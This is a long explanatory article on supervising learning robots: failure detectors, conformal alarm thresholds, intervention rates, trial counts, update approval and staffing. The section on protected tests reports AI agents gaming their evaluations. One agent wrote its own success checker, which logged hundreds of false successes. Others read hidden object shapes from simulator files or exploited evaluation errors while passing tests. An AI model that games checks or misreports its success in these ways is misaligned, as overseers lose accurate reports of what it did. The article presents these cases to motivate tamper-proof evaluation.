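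The first row shows the researchers' main result. That version also gave the earliest warnings of those that required both signs, on average 30 per cent of the way through the time allowed for the task. But the researchers chose the type of threshold and the window length that worked best across these same tasks, so FIPER may do worse on a new one. Its performance also varied between tasks, with the two percentages averaging 66 for sorting blocks and 96 for pushing the chair.

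Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches 91 per cent of failures. Suppose 10 of a robot's 100 daily runs will fail. With the figures in the first row, FIPER would catch about nine of them and raise about 32 false alarms. More than three quarters of its calls for help would be needless, and the person answering them might reasonably stop hurrying.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to give earlier warnings by predicting an action's results. One network learns from successful and failed runs to score how risky the current scene looks. Another predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its proposed movements, and the predicted scene is scored the same way. The system raises an alarm if either score is too high. FIPER raised far too many false alarms when either of its warning signs was enough to trigger one, but ReAP's scores are probably more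 specific to failure because they are learned partly from failed runs.

Liu and colleagues compared the two detectors on ten long simulated tasks, using two general-purpose robot policies. Accuracy is again the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm. The average time of the first alarm treats a missed failure as an alarm at 100 per cent of the run.

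| | FIPER | ReAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the π₀ policy | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Average time of alarm with π₀ | 52% of the run | 40% of the run |
| Accuracy with the OpenVLA policy | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Average time of alarm with OpenVLA | 81% of the run | 33% of the run |

ReAP was no more accurate on these tasks, but it gave people more time to act. However, someone has to collect failed runs first, which is easy in a simulator but may be expensive or dangerous on a real robot.

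### Setting the threshold

Many detectors, including these two, set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a method that uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms. In a simple version, someone records 19 successful runs, notes the highest failure score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest of these 19 scores. A new successful run causes a false alarm only if its score goes above all of them.

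The method assumes that the 20 runs are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Each run is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability that it is the new one is

P(false alarm) ≤ 1/(19 + 1) = 5%.

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a robot that completes 100 successful runs a day makes about five needless calls. If the threshold is the highest score among n calibration runs, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1). A limit of 1 per cent therefore requires 99 runs. With ten runs, as in FIPER's real tasks, the lowest limit this rule can guarantee is about 9 per cent.

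The 5 per cent is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, and is not guaranteed for any particular set. If all 19 runs went unusually smoothly, the threshold will be too low and stay too low. The probability that a threshold set this way has a true false-alarm rate above 10 per cent can be as high as 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5 per cent. If a company calibrated robots separately for many customers, about one customer in seven could get more than ten needless calls a day.

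The guarantee covers only false alarms. The calculation includes no failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how many failures the detector will miss. Suppose the software replaced each run's score with a random number. The 5 per cent limit would still hold, because a new number would be the highest of 20 only one time in 20, and the supervisor would still get about five needless calls a day. But the alarm would also go off in only 5 per cent of failed runs and miss the other 95 per cent.

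Measuring how many failures a detector misses requires testing it on failures. With data from failed runs, conformal prediction can also limit missed failures, but only for failures like those in the data. *INSIGHT* (2025), which triggers calls for help based on a robot model's uncertainty about its own outputs, illustrates the value of such information, since its most reliable version learned from detailed labels. It used conformal prediction mainly as a baseline.

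### When the robot, the people or the room changes

Calibration runs stop being exchangeable with new ones when conditions change. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) say the guarantee does not strictly hold once a robot is in use, because the surroundings, the operators' behaviour, the hardware and the sensors can change. They calibrated a failure detector for a two-armed robot that handles cables in data centres, and recommend recalibrating during long deployments.

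A robot's uncertainty can exceed a threshold far more often than intended. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a threshold set so that the uncertainty would exceed it at 10 per cent of planning steps. On another set of tasks, the uncertainty exceeded it at 39 per cent of steps. Even on the original set, the figure was 33.3 per cent when the controller changed its behaviour in response to the uncertainty, because this changed which situations it met. A robot that calls for help has a similar problem, since each call changes what happens next.

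FIPER's results probably show the same effect. The researchers averaged them over targets that allowed false alarms in 1 to 10 per cent of successful runs. The average target was 5.5 per cent, but the two kinds of threshold with a guarantee produced false alarms in 13 and 16 per cent of successful runs. The guarantee applies only to familiar conditions, and the researchers had deliberately changed some of the test scenes.

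Thresholds sometimes carry over to new tasks. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), failure scores during successful runs looked much the same on new tasks as on old ones. Designers can also prepare for change by calibrating on varied runs. In *SAFECAST* (2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues added distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration runs. On a real arm, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 with one robot policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. F1 is high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. With the first policy, though, raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because most of the runs failed.

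A robot that keeps learning poses a further problem because its own updates change the signals the detector uses. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured this using 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms. They trained a detector on one task, then switched to another task and a different version of the policy. Before the switch, the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful run of the same task 62 per cent of the time. After it, the figure fell to 53.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A new threshold cannot fix this, because it changes how many runs cause an alarm but not which runs score highest.

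The proposed remedy is to let the detector learn too. After each run, a person or an automatic check reports whether the run succeeded, and the software adjusts the last layer of the detector's network. After a switch, the updated detector ranks 65.6 per cent of pairs correctly, which is better than the frozen detector but still gets about one pair in three the wrong way round.

The threshold also changes, but only after successful runs, since only those can produce false alarms:

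new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (A − 0.1),

where A is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if there was not. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each quiet success lowers it by 0.005. One false alarm therefore balances nine quiet successes, which keeps the long-term rate near 10 per cent even if conditions change. The guarantee is weak at first. After N successful runs, the overall false-alarm rate is within 21/N of the target, so it could be as high as 31 per cent after 100 runs and 12.1 per cent after 1,000. Jadhav and colleagues note that this limit, too, says nothing about how many failures the detector catches.

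With this approach, people don't have to watch the robot, but outcomes still have to be judged. It also depends on those judgements being correct. If a faulty success check records spilled drinks as successes, the detector will learn not to call for help over spills. Fewer calls can therefore mean either that the robot has improved or that its detector has got worse.

A teacher can also start doing the task differently. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), the robot handles this by comparing its predictions with the teacher's occasional feedback and asking for more feedback when the two stop matching. This works only if the teacher gives enough feedback to reveal the change.

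### Failures that leave no trace

When a robot tutor congratulates a child who has just given up, a detector like FIPER may not call for help. The game looks familiar, the robot has praised many children in similar positions, and its policy has high confidence in the action. The child's reaction might reveal the mistake, so a natural idea is to have the robot watch people's faces.

In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in 240 conversations between 40 people and a robot that explained recipes. The robot followed scripts with deliberate mistakes. It interrupted people, told them too much or too little, and made irrelevant comments. After each exchange, people pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. They reported mistakes in 27.2 per cent of exchanges.

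The researchers then trained software to identify these exchanges from video of the person. The best version did no better than chance, scoring 0.48 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The same approach scored 0.78 on short clips of people who looked obviously confused, so the software could recognise confusion when it was visible. The people in the recorded exchanges had noticed the robot's mistakes but often had not shown it. Seventeen human raters who watched 20 of the exchanges without sound were right only 56 per cent of the time.

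The laboratory setting may have made this worse. The participants probably expected mistakes, nothing depended on the conversation, and they had a button for complaints. The software and the raters also could not hear what anyone said. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes earlier research in which people reacted more visibly when a robot made an error, with looks, words and movements that depended partly on how serious the error was. But without context, these reactions are ambiguous and can cause false alarms, because someone who frowns may be reacting to a recipe rather than to a robot's mistake.

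Janssens and colleagues suggest designing conversations in which the robot asks for feedback. A robot could ask "Was that helpful?" or have a button that calls a person. These measures suit an adult who knows what to expect from the robot. A young child or a person with dementia may not recognise a mistake or may not want to complain, so someone else should still watch or review the sessions. A robot tutor could reasonably call for help with a jammed arm while a teacher continues to approve what it says.

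### Asking too often or too late

A call is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the interruption. If p is the probability of failure, q the probability that a person can prevent it, F the cost of the failure and c the cost of the call, the robot should call when

p × q × F > c.

As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose a call takes two minutes of someone's time, a tangled cable takes 20 minutes to fix, and a person who answers promptly can prevent the tangle 80 per cent of the time. The robot should call when the probability of a tangle exceeds 2/(0.8 × 20), or 12.5 per cent. For a failure that costs 200 minutes, it should call at 1.25 per cent. One threshold for all tasks would therefore ask too often about cables or too seldom about expensive failures. If the robot calls so late that a person can prevent only 20 per cent of tangles, a call is worthwhile only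 when a tangle is at least as likely as not. (Nobody should use this formula to decide whether to risk an injury, which is a matter for fixed limits.)

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to estimate when help would be useful. Asking too often tires people and makes them ignore alerts, while asking too late leaves the robot stuck or beyond rescue. The robot explores tunnels, and a person can help by marking a location for it to drive to. It learned from 134 simulated missions to predict how well it would do by itself and how much progress it would make after a person helped. It lost a point if it asked for help, got no answer and then made progress anyway.

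Tests in simulation and with real users compared the trained robot with robots that followed simpler rules, such as raising an alert after moving less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. The trained robot explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts. It helped novices without making experts perform worse. But the training treated help as useful whenever progress followed it, and the robot might sometimes have made that progress by itself.

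The timing of the call matters too. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Mid-task interruptions made people slower, more anxious and more prone to errors. A robot that can wait safely should therefore hold a minor question until the person reaches a break. If it cannot wait safely, it should move to a safe state before calling, because the person needs time to respond and may not be free to answer.

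## Judging from evidence whether supervision can be reduced

The usual measure of how much supervision a robot seems to need is the intervention rate, the share of its working time taken up by interventions. The rate is easy to collect because the software already records who is in control, and it usually falls as the robot learns. But it describes the robot and supervisor working together, and someone who wants to remove the supervisor needs to know what the robot would do without one.

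### What falling rates have shown

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the rate over N attempts at a task as

rate = (1/N) × Σ (mᵢ/Tᵢ),

where attempt i lasts Tᵢ time steps and an intervention is under way in mᵢ of them. It recommends reporting the rate together with the success rate and the settings of the detector that triggers calls, because a different threshold can produce a different rate.

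Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, trained robot arms on four tasks, including hanging up a mug and folding a towel. Each policy started from 50 demonstrations and went through three rounds of trials, with retraining between rounds. The system called for a person when a failure detector raised an alarm. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, a 2022 method in which a person watches all the time. But ARMADA started from a higher rate, because after a failure the robot backs up to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. Its larger drop therefore does not show that it needed less help at the end. People also still had to reset the scenes.

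A robot that needs little human control may still fail often when it works alone. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a system that updates a robot's policy while it works. In 41 successful attempts at putting a screwdriver bit into a holder, a person controlled the robot for only 3.69 per cent of the time. That figure leaves out failed attempts, which the software discarded. In 20 further attempts with no takeovers, the robot reached 80 per cent of the task's milestones. There are only two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it, so the robot must have completed the task in 12 to 16 of the 20 attempts. The rate of human control fell during the session, but Gu and colleagues treat it as a measure of the supervisor's burden, not of the robot's ability, and note that learning may not have caused the fall.

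The gap between success with and without human help is wider in *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), where robot arms learned to insert a marker into a holder, thread a nut onto a peg and route a cable through two clips. With an operator ready to take over, robot and operator together completed 98 per cent of 1,009 attempts. In the final tests without help, the best policies succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts with the marker, 72 per cent with the nut and 34 per cent with the cable. On the nut task, one training method produced better policies than another, although people controlled the robot for a similar share of the time under both.

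The rate of intervention can also fall when a robot really has become more independent. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) corrected and retrained robots over four rounds on eight tasks, two of them simulated. The time people spent in control during each attempt fell by an average of 72 per cent. In separate tests without help, every policy succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time, and the average success rate was 68.3 percentage points higher than at the start. These tests are much better evidence for reducing supervision than the 72 per cent fall.

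### Why the rate can fall when the robot has not improved

The number of interventions depends on the supervisor as well as on the robot:

interventions = errors × share of errors the supervisor catches + needless interventions.

Suppose a robot makes 20 errors in 100 attempts. An alert supervisor who catches 90 per cent of them intervenes 18 times. After several hours, the same person may catch only half and intervene 10 times. The intervention rate has almost halved, although the robot makes as many errors as before. Interventions can also stay level while a robot improves, as the Plymouth teacher's did.

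The intervention rate also falls when the robot is given easier work. Ankile and colleagues found that one policy succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts overall, but that a quarter of the starting positions produced 95 per cent of its failures. It therefore failed in about 53 per cent of attempts from that quarter and about 1 per cent of the others. If an operator stopped placing objects in the difficult quarter, perhaps without noticing, the failure rate would drop from 14 to about 1 per cent even if the robot had learned nothing. The researchers' own method instead deliberately returned to positions where the robot had failed, which can keep the intervention rate high while the robot improves.

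A robot can lower the share of each attempt spent under human control by working more slowly. A ten-second takeover is 17 per cent of a one-minute attempt but only 8 per cent of a two-minute one.

The hardest problem is that once someone rescues a robot, no one can see what it would have done alone. Some takeovers prevent an accident, while others interrupt a robot that was about to recover. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the area a robot covered after a novice stepped in did not differ significantly from the area it covered alone, and some novices made it perform worse. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better without any human help. Luo and colleagues point out that automatic rescue software can also hide mistakes unless the records preserve what happened before the rescue.

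An assessor can at least calculate the lowest and highest accident rates the robot might have had without supervision. Suppose a robot has no accidents in 300 supervised attempts, but the supervisor takes over in 12. If every takeover was needless, the robot would have had no accidents in those attempts on its own. If every takeover prevented an accident, it would have had accidents in 4 per cent of them, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 or 7 per cent. Narrowing this range requires tests with less at stake, using plastic cups instead of glasses, for example, in which the supervisor steps in only to prevent real harm. Any attempt the supervisor stops then counts as a failure.

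### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a robot working alone causes a harmful event in a share p of its trials, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials pass without a harmful event is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 per cent, the probability of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Someone who sees 300 clean trials can therefore rule out a rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. In general, n clean trials support a rate below

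1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Clean trials in a row | Harmful events, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Below 45% |
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 25 | Below 11% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |

Most robot experiments sit near the top of this table. Ai and colleagues tested each real task 25 times, which is a lot of work when the kitchen must be reset by hand. Their robot hung up a mug in 23 of the 25 attempts. This supports a failure rate below about 23 per cent, which is useful for comparing training methods but not for deciding to leave the robot unsupervised. Their four household tasks averaged 83 seconds, so 3,000 attempts would take about 69 hours even if resetting took no time.

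A single harmful event in n trials raises the upper limit on the event rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. One event in 3,000 trials therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1.6 in a thousand. The robot would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no further events, to support a limit of one in a thousand. Fixing the cause of the event does not justify leaving it out, because the fix produces a different robot from the one in the trials.

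The tester also has to choose n in advance. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote and improved programs for real robot arms, and practice on most tasks stopped after ten successes in a row. A robot that succeeds only 80 per cent of the time will produce such a streak after an average of about 42 attempts, so stopping at a streak can make a robot look more reliable than it is. When Wang and colleagues then tested the finished programs on scenes that a person had arranged, the programs succeeded less often than they had during practice.

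Choosing among many robots has a similar effect. If a company tests 20 versions that each cause harm in 1 per cent of trials, on average one of them will complete 300 trials without causing harm. The company therefore cannot treat that version as if it had been the only one tested.

Trials are also less independent than they look. Luo and colleagues warn that trials sharing scenes, resets or training runs carry less information than the simple calculation assumes. A common rule of thumb for trials in groups of k is

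effective number = n/(1 + (k − 1)r),

where r measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. As an illustration, take 300 trials in ten kitchens, 30 in each. If r is 0.1, they are worth about 77 independent trials and support a rate of about 4 per cent instead of 1. If the kitchen entirely decides the outcome, they are worth ten. Testing in another kitchen is then far more useful than another day in the same one.

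Whether a rate of one harmful event in a thousand jobs is acceptable depends on the harm and on how often the robot works. At that rate, a thousand robots that each do 100 jobs a day would cause 100 harmful events a day. For serious injuries, an acceptable rate might be one in a million or lower, and supporting even one in a million would take three million trials without an injury. Nobody will run that many before deployment, so protection against such injuries has to come mainly from fixed limits, and trials can only check that those limits work.

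### Why the count restarts after an update

Suppose a robot completes 2,900 trials without causing harm, receives an update and completes another 100 without harm. Only the last 100 trials test the new policy, and they are enough to support a harm rate below 3 per cent. All 3,000 would support a rate below one in a thousand only if the policy had not changed. If the update had raised the rate to 3 per cent, the robot would still get through 100 trials without harm about one time in 20.

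The same problem arises in training. In *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns from a store that mixes demonstrations, human corrections and attempts by earlier policies. Yang and colleagues explain that a score fitted to the outcomes in such a store describes the mixture, which may not correspond to any policy a robot could run. An assessor who pools trials from before and after an update makes a similar mistake.

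Frequent updates make it harder to gather enough evidence. TIDE releases a new policy after every five successful attempts. Even if all five are free of harm, they support only the claim that the rate of harm is below 45 per cent, and the next policy then replaces the one that was tested. A robot that changes this often can improve quickly under supervision, but it never builds up the evidence needed to work without it. Before people reduce supervision, the learning has to pause, or at least any new policies have to stay out of use until one version completes its trials.

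Trials of an old version can still count as evidence for a new one if there is a separate reason to believe that the new version is no worse. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian methods for this situation. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. For a learned policy, "no worse" is hard to justify. Suppose trials of the old version support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, and a comparison shows that the new version's rate is at most 5 percentage points higher. Together, these results support only a rate below 5.1 per cent, with slightly less confidence. To preserve the original 0.1 per cent, the comparison would have to be almost as large as the original trial.

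Ma and Wu (2026) note in *When Validation Stops Learning* that if developers could prove an update cannot alter old behaviour, they would not need to keep checking that behaviour. For instance, they might be able to prove from the software's structure that adding sentences for one game leaves the software for another game untouched. Such proofs are much harder when a single network controls everything the robot does.

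### Tests that learning cannot alter

All of these counts depend on someone or something judging correctly whether a trial was clean. In one simulated *SEAR* run, an AI agent practising on its own saved a program for recognising success. Luo and colleagues report that the program passed 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91 per cent of them, so the agent's own records showed hundreds of false successes. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while two comparable runs without the program reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent.

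A protected test prevents this by keeping the judgement out of the learner's reach. For its final results, *SEAR* used a separate judging program that received only the finished policy and ignored any success the policy reported. The agent could practise freely on one set of starting positions and receive scores on another. The judging program used a third set, which the agent had never seen, once at the end. Some agents still got around the barrier, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files. On a real robot, the equivalent of the judging program would be a separate camera or scale that the learning software cannot adjust, and a person who checks a sample of the results.

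A protected test becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on it, because they end up selecting for the quirks of the test. Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark on which AI agents improved their scores on tests they could consult, then lost between 19 and 41 points out of 100 on hidden variations. Developers therefore need new starting positions, and ideally new objects and rooms, for each important decision. They can reuse the old ones for practice.

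The test also has to change as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues give the example of a sensor that detects whether an object has left the table. This is informative while the robot mostly misses the object, but a stronger policy may lift it every time and crush it. The test then needs to measure force as well. That addition makes it a better test of the original goal, whereas dropping the requirement not to crush things would change the goal.

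A robot can pass many small tests and still be unable to do the job. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a simulation in which accepted changes kept passing their tests while the robot never completed the target task. Luo and colleagues report that this went on for 123 rounds. Learning had concentrated on the first step of a long sequence, and the agent had exploited errors in the evaluation. At least one protected test should therefore cover the whole job.

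### Approving an update

A higher score for the new version can be luck, so an approval rule usually requires a lower confidence bound on the improvement to exceed zero or some chosen margin. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) gives a simple version. If the old and new policies succeed in k₁ of n₁ and k₂ of n₂ attempts, it calculates an adjusted success rate for each,

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2),

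and then the margin of error for the difference:

w = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/(n₁ + 2) + p₂(1 − p₂)/(n₂ + 2)].

The system adopts the new policy immediately only if its success rate exceeds the old policy's by at least 1.5w. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts and the new one in 75. Then w is about 12.7 percentage points, and the required gain is about 19. The observed gain is only 15 points, so there is a second comparison, in which both policies start from the same positions. The developers added the factor of 1.5 after the system, using an earlier version of the rule, adopted a policy whose gain exactly met an 8-point margin.

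An average gain can hide lost skills. Ankile and colleagues compared policies from two training methods on 300 paired attempts at inserting a marker. The better method succeeded in 78 cases where the other failed and failed in 43 where the other succeeded, a net gain of 35 cases, or 11.7 percentage points. If these had been an old and a new version of the same robot, a customer who mostly used it in the 43 cases would have found the new version worse. Some of the 43 could be chance, since the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time. An approval test should therefore report results for each task and each difficult condition, and set a maximum acceptable loss for each.

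Developers should also compare each new version with the best earlier one. In an example from Ma and Wu, a robot's success rate on an old task rises from 30 to 90 per cent and later falls to 26 per cent. If the developers allow a loss of 5 points and always compare with the original version, the last version passes, although its success rate is 64 points below the best. Ma and Wu instead make a new version the reference whenever a test shows that it is at least as good as the current one.

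Repeated attempts at approval need a stricter rule each time. If every test has a 5 per cent chance of approving a bad update, a developer who keeps submitting bad updates will eventually get one through. Ma and Wu use new trials for each attempt and give attempt t an allowed error of

6δ/(π²t²),

where δ is the allowed error over all attempts together. With δ at 5 per cent, the first attempt gets about 3 per cent, the second 0.8 and the tenth 0.03. Later attempts therefore need more trials.

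In simulation, checking changes to a robot's software before adopting them has improved results. Luo and colleagues describe an AI system that revises the software around a robot's policy. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds. Accepting only those that beat the current version raised success on new tests from 51 to 67 per cent. Another system, Robo-COP, reached 73.8 per cent when it checked each retrained policy before adopting it, compared with 65.8 per cent when it retrained on a fixed schedule.

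### What a strict rule costs

A rule that rejects every update blocks the bad ones but also keeps the robot from improving. Ma and Wu measured this loss with a simulated robot that learned to move ten kinds of object the right distance with a single push. The robot started with two kinds and received eight proposed updates in each of 32 runs, for a total of 256.

Two rules for admitting policy updates were compared with the same allowed error. The more cautious rule uses only the fact that the difference between two outcomes must lie between −1 and 1. The paired rule runs the old and new policies from the same starting positions and counts how often one succeeds where the other fails. With 2,000 attempts available for each decision, the cautious rule admitted none of the updates and the paired rule admitted 81, or 31.6 per cent. Neither admitted an update that broke the requirements. With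 20,000 attempts, the paired rule admitted 229 and the cautious rule still admitted none.

The difference comes from how the rules treat an unchanged skill. Suppose there are three comparisons to make and the robot may lose no more than 5 percentage points on an old task. Even if the old and new policies never differ on that task, the cautious rule needs 4,229 pairs of attempts to establish that the skill has survived, while the paired rule needs 117. If a rule approves nothing, it makes sense to look for a more efficient comparison before lowering the standard.

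In a further experiment, each decision affected what the robot learned next.

| Rule, with 2,000 attempts per decision | Updates adopted | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% |
| Cautious rule | 0% | 31.4% |
| Paired rule | 37.1% | 59.6% |
| Always update, training on old and new tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Always update, training on the new task only | 100% | 28.1% |

The robot did best with no approval rule, provided its training included examples from earlier tasks. Without those examples, accepting every update did worse than never learning anything new. Ma and Wu's simulation was deliberately easy, since the robot always knew which kind of object it had and could adjust to a new kind without changing how it handled the others. They did not test a physical robot, and the simulation included no risk of damage or injury. Their results are a good reason to train on old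 examples and to count the useful updates that a rule rejects, but they don't justify skipping tests on a robot that works near people.

How strict the rule for adopting updates should be also depends on whether someone is supervising the robot. While a teacher approves each action, a bad update mostly means she has to make some extra corrections, and a lenient rule lets the robot learn faster. Once nobody is watching, the same update can do harm until someone discovers it. It makes sense to adopt updates freely during close supervision and to apply the strict rule to any version that will work without that supervision.

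### Trials in stages and a way back

Luo and colleagues propose that an update should pass software tests before guarded physical trials under stated conditions. Testers should record which assumptions each stage tested. For example, a simulated trial can show that the policy does not send impossible commands, but finding out how hard the gripper squeezes requires a trial with a real one. Since an update can invalidate a fixed limit, the physical trials have to include the limits and the failure detector that the new version will use.

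A useful next stage is to run the new version on one robot, in one room, under the closer supervision that the old version no longer needs. If it behaves well there, supervision can be reduced to the old version's current level. This takes some attention after each update, which is another reason to release updates in batches.

An update can pass every test and still go wrong. Reloading only the old policy may not be enough, because it may not work with a newer memory format or prediction model. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend saving and restoring compatible components as a set. For a robot arm, the set would probably include the policy, the scaling of its actions, its detector and the detector's threshold. Someone should practise restoring the set before an emergency. If the robot's body and surroundings have not changed, the evidence from the set's earlier trials still applies, so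 the robot can return to the level of supervision that those trials supported.

### A procedure for stepping back

A sensible procedure treats each type of action separately. Someone decides what counts as a harmful event and how often it would be acceptable. The number of clean trials follows from 3/n. For a robot that clears tables in a café, with assumed numbers, it might look like this:

| Action | Acceptable rate of accidents | Clean trials needed |
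|---|---|---|
| Stacking plastic cups | 1 in 20 | About 60 |
| Carrying empty glasses | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Carrying hot drinks past customers | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |

During the trials, the café should record:

- accidents and near misses in attempts that nobody helped with, counted from the last update;
- every takeover, with its reason, so that a habit does not look like a rescue;
- failures that a person found afterwards and the robot did not report;
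- the conditions, such as the room, the time of day and who was supervising.

The café should also check the supervisor, for instance by mixing recordings of known errors into a review session and counting how many the person notices. Ankile and colleagues kept their operators from knowing which policy was running, which stops a person from being more lenient with the version they expect to be better. A café comparing two versions can do the same.

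Approval of each action is the first form of supervision to drop, for actions that are frequent, easy to undo and unlikely to hurt anyone, such as stacking plastic cups. Approval takes more attention than any other form of supervision except teleoperation, and frequent actions soon produce enough trials to judge the robot. Counting the proposals that would have caused an accident is useful preparation, but it doesn't show how the robot would perform alone, because the supervisor's choices have kept it out of dangerous situations and stopped its errors from building up. The supervisor should therefore keep watching after approval ends and intervene only to prevent harm.

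The watched attempts help show whether the supervisor can leave and let the robot call for help when it needs it. Besides a clean record in those attempts, this step requires that someone has tested the robot's failure detector on real or staged failures. A person should keep watching for any kind of failure that the detector cannot recognise.

Later audits should be the last control to be reduced, because after the supervisor leaves they are the main way to find failures that the robot missed. Auditing only a sample of jobs also makes evidence slower to collect. If people check a random 10 per cent of jobs, the robot has to do about 3,000 jobs before they have checked 300.

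Restoring supervision should take much less evidence than removing it, because a mistaken return costs some working hours while a mistaken delay can injure someone. The café should decide the triggers before it steps back:

- **A serious accident or a near miss.** One is enough. Closer supervision returns for that type of action on every robot with the same policy.
- **Too many minor accidents.** If the acceptable rate is 1 in 100, a robot at exactly that rate has about a 2 per cent chance of four or more accidents in 100 jobs. Four is therefore a reasonable trigger.
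- **A failure that the robot did not report.** The supervisor returns until someone has found out why the detector missed it and tested the repair.
- **A change that the trials did not cover.** This could be an update, a new gripper, a different room or a new group of people, such as children in a café that used to serve only adults.
- **Missing evidence.** If the audits stop or the recordings disappear, nobody can tell whether the accident rate is still acceptable.

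When a trigger occurs, supervision should return to the last level at which a person could have prevented the event. For example, if the robot nearly scalds a customer, someone should watch it carry hot drinks, but supervision for plastic cups can stay the same. If developers then correct the policy, the correction is an update, so the count for hot drinks restarts from zero.

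## One supervisor for several robots

A supervisor who stays in the café for a robot that needs help twice a day spends most of the shift waiting. A remote supervisor can divide their time among several robots, but sees only what the cameras show, cannot pick up a broken glass, and cannot help when the connection fails. They may also be busy with one robot when another needs help.

### Two people and twelve robots

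Two people at Shanghai AI Laboratory supervised twelve robot arms while the arms learned laboratory chores. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work was divided.

The floor operator walks among the robots and watches them. When one seems about to fail, the operator presses a key on a portable keyboard to request a takeover. The operator also resets the scene after each attempt and deliberately arranges objects in ways that often make the policy fail. The teleoperator stays seated, wearing a virtual-reality headset. When the floor operator or a learned model triggers a takeover request, the software discards the robot's queued actions, holds the robot in standby and sends its camera view to the headset. The teleoperator then controls the arm and completes the task.

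The work is divided this way mainly because good teleoperation takes weeks or months to learn. For example, a teleoperator inserting a test tube has to slow down near the hole and lift the tube high enough to clear the rack. Walking between robots and tidying tables would waste this skill. The floor operator sees many robots run the same policy and soon recognises its usual failures.

The robots' own attempts also went into training. Software cut each recording into pieces, kept those in which the robot made progress or recovered from a mistake, and discarded those in which it stood idle or caused a failure. After one round of training on the stirrer task and two on the others, the results were:

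| Task | Success before | Success after | Completed per hour before | Completed per hour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 80% | 10 | 42 |
| Load a plate into a laboratory reader | 30% | 90% | 13 | 42 |
| Move four test tubes to another rack | 35% | 95% | 14 | 37 |
| Put a stir bar in a beaker and the beaker on a stirrer | 55% | 90% | 66 | 112 |

The first round made the robots slower at three of the four tasks. They had learned from the teleoperator how to recover from mistakes but still made them. On the refrigerator task, the average time rose from 72 to 85 seconds, then fell to 67 after the second round, when the training data included more smooth attempts.

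These gains took 1,627 recorded rescues. When Zhai and colleagues trained policies on the same rescues without the robots' own attempts, the success rate rose less than half as much on average, which shows the value of reusing the attempts. Both methods used two people for twelve robots, and the researchers tested no other ratio, so the results do not show that this is the right number of people.

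Two people also could not have rescued every robot. If all twelve worked on the refrigerator task without a break, they would fail roughly 480 times an hour at the original success rate and 125 at the final one. In a laboratory, most failures only require a reset. A home has no floor operator to sweep up broken glass, so the same staffing would be much riskier there.

### Home robots in late 2026

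Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots could do in 2026, found that companies were using robots commercially for navigation but not for most household tasks. Companies that sell home robots therefore also provide human help.

Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco in late July 2026. According to the company's website, quoted in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, one trained operator controls the robot throughout a visit. Tau's operators therefore work remotely but do not yet supervise several robots at once, so an hour of cleaning takes at least an hour of an operator's work.

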